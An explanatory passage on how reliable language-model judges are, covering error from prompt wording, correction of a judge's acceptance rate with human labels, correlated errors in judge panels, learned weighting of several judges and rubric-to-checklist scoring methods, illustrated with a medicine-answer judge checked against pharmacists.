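Averaging can make a result steadier without making it more accurate. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate under a given wording differs from the pharmacists' rate by a shared error *b*, which is the same for every wording, plus a part that varies between wordings with standard deviation *s*. After averaging over *V* wordings, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *s*² ÷ *V*

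If *b* is 4 points and *s* is 3, the typical error is √(16 + 9) = 5.0 points with one wording and √(16 + 1.8) = 4.2 points with five. Adding more wordings can't reduce it below 4 points. The medicine judge might apply "any risk" so strictly that it rejects every answer that allows two medicines together. Five faithful paraphrases would produce the same rejections, and their agreement would look like good evidence that the rejections were correct.

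Human labels can correct such an error, at least in the average. The International Network mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form works as follows:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 300 that the pharmacists have labelled, the judge accepts 72% and the pharmacists accept 66%. The corrected rate is 70 + (66 − 72) = 64%. If the judge and the pharmacists disagree on 12% of the sample, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

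The correction also protects the average against changes in prompt wording. If a stricter prompt lowers the judge's rate by 5 points on both sets of answers, the corrected rate stays at 64%. But the correction doesn't fix individual verdicts. It also requires a random sample of answers or suitable weights, so a test set with extra borderline answers can't be used unweighted.

### Panels of judges

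Replacing one judge with a panel should help if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven vendors, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had been labeled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

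The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation *φ* between their errors:

effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18. Five judges with the same correlation are worth 1.95, and no number of them can exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different vendors didn't solve the problem, since the three most similar pairs were all from different vendors.

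All nine judges also agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. These shared errors don't come from one particular prompt, since rewording every judge's prompt left the effective number of judges at 2.17 and reversing the order of the labels left it at 2.15. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

Kohli stresses that the panel was no better than its best member. Its accuracy was 72.0% on the main test and 77.7% on a second dataset, against 71.8% and 84.2% for the best judge. But a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge, and a judge picked at random would average 67.5% on the main test, 4.5 points below the panel. People also disagree on many of the task's items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority rejected. Such disagreement can't explain all the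 shared errors, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items with at least 80% human agreement.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models were worth 3.51 independent judges. It also points out that when ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, a test that treats their 1,000 votes as independent observations overstates the certainty. Each pair should count as one observation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* includes the correlation of errors among its measures of a judge's reliability, which is sensible for anyone who reports a panel's verdict.

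These findings are compatible with Messing's advice to add judges before adding wordings. Kohli measures whether the verdicts are correct, while Messing measures how much a result would vary with a different choice of judges. A panel reduces that variation even when all its members are biased in the same direction.

A program can also learn how much weight to give each judge. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained small models to combine the scores of ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The best combination explained 57.8% of the variation in the target scores, compared with 49.8% for a simple average. An ordinary linear regression explained 54.4%, achieving more than half of that gain.

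Sprejer and colleagues also report that the learned combinations were more robust than the average when the rubrics shifted. They simulated these shifts by stretching or moving the judges' scores without changing how the texts ranked. This imitates a judge that becomes stricter, but not a rewording that changes which of two texts scores higher. The target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the experiment doesn't show that the method matches real people's preferences.

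### Turning the rubric into a fixed checklist

Another approach is to have the judge interpret the rubric only once. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* presents a system called RULERS that works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The program stores the checklist with a hash, a code that reveals any later change, and uses the same checklist for every text.
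2. The judge marks each item on the checklist as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. The program checks the citations against the text.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the marks to the human scale.

When GPT-4o-mini judged student essays, asking for a score directly gave a weighted kappa of 0.458, and RULERS raised it to 0.708. Applying the statistical adjustment from RULERS's third stage to the direct scores raised their kappa to 0.541, so the adjustment alone accounts for about a third of the gain. On summaries judged by two Llama models, however, a simpler checklist method agreed with people better than RULERS did.

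The contribution of the fixed checklist is less certain. When the judge had to interpret the raw rubric for each text, kappa fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07, but no drop was clearly larger than the sampling error. The test with reworded rubrics also compares only agreement with human scores, so it can miss changes in individual scores.

A hash guarantees that nobody has altered the checklist, but a developer can also keep an ordinary prompt unchanged by saving and reusing it. The rubric's wording may also affect the checklist that the model writes, so two teams with equivalent rubrics could end up with different checklists. The checklist's readability is more useful than the hash. If the checklist for the medicine judge includes the item "The answer allows a combination with a known interaction", a pharmacist can see how the model has interpreted "any risk" and correct it before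 the judge scores any answers. If nobody corrects a misreading, RULERS will apply it to every answer.

### Training and extra instructions

Developers who train their own judges can also include many versions of the same rubric in the training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a training method for safety judges that gradually introduces more varied wordings to make their verdicts more consistent. Most users of commercial models don't have this option.

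Telling the judge to be fair is easier, but it can backfire, as Padolsey's instruction to avoid position bias did with one style of label. In another of those tests, a similar instruction led judges to choose option A only 26.6% of the time, when their choices had been more balanced without it. An added instruction therefore needs the same testing as any other change to the prompt.
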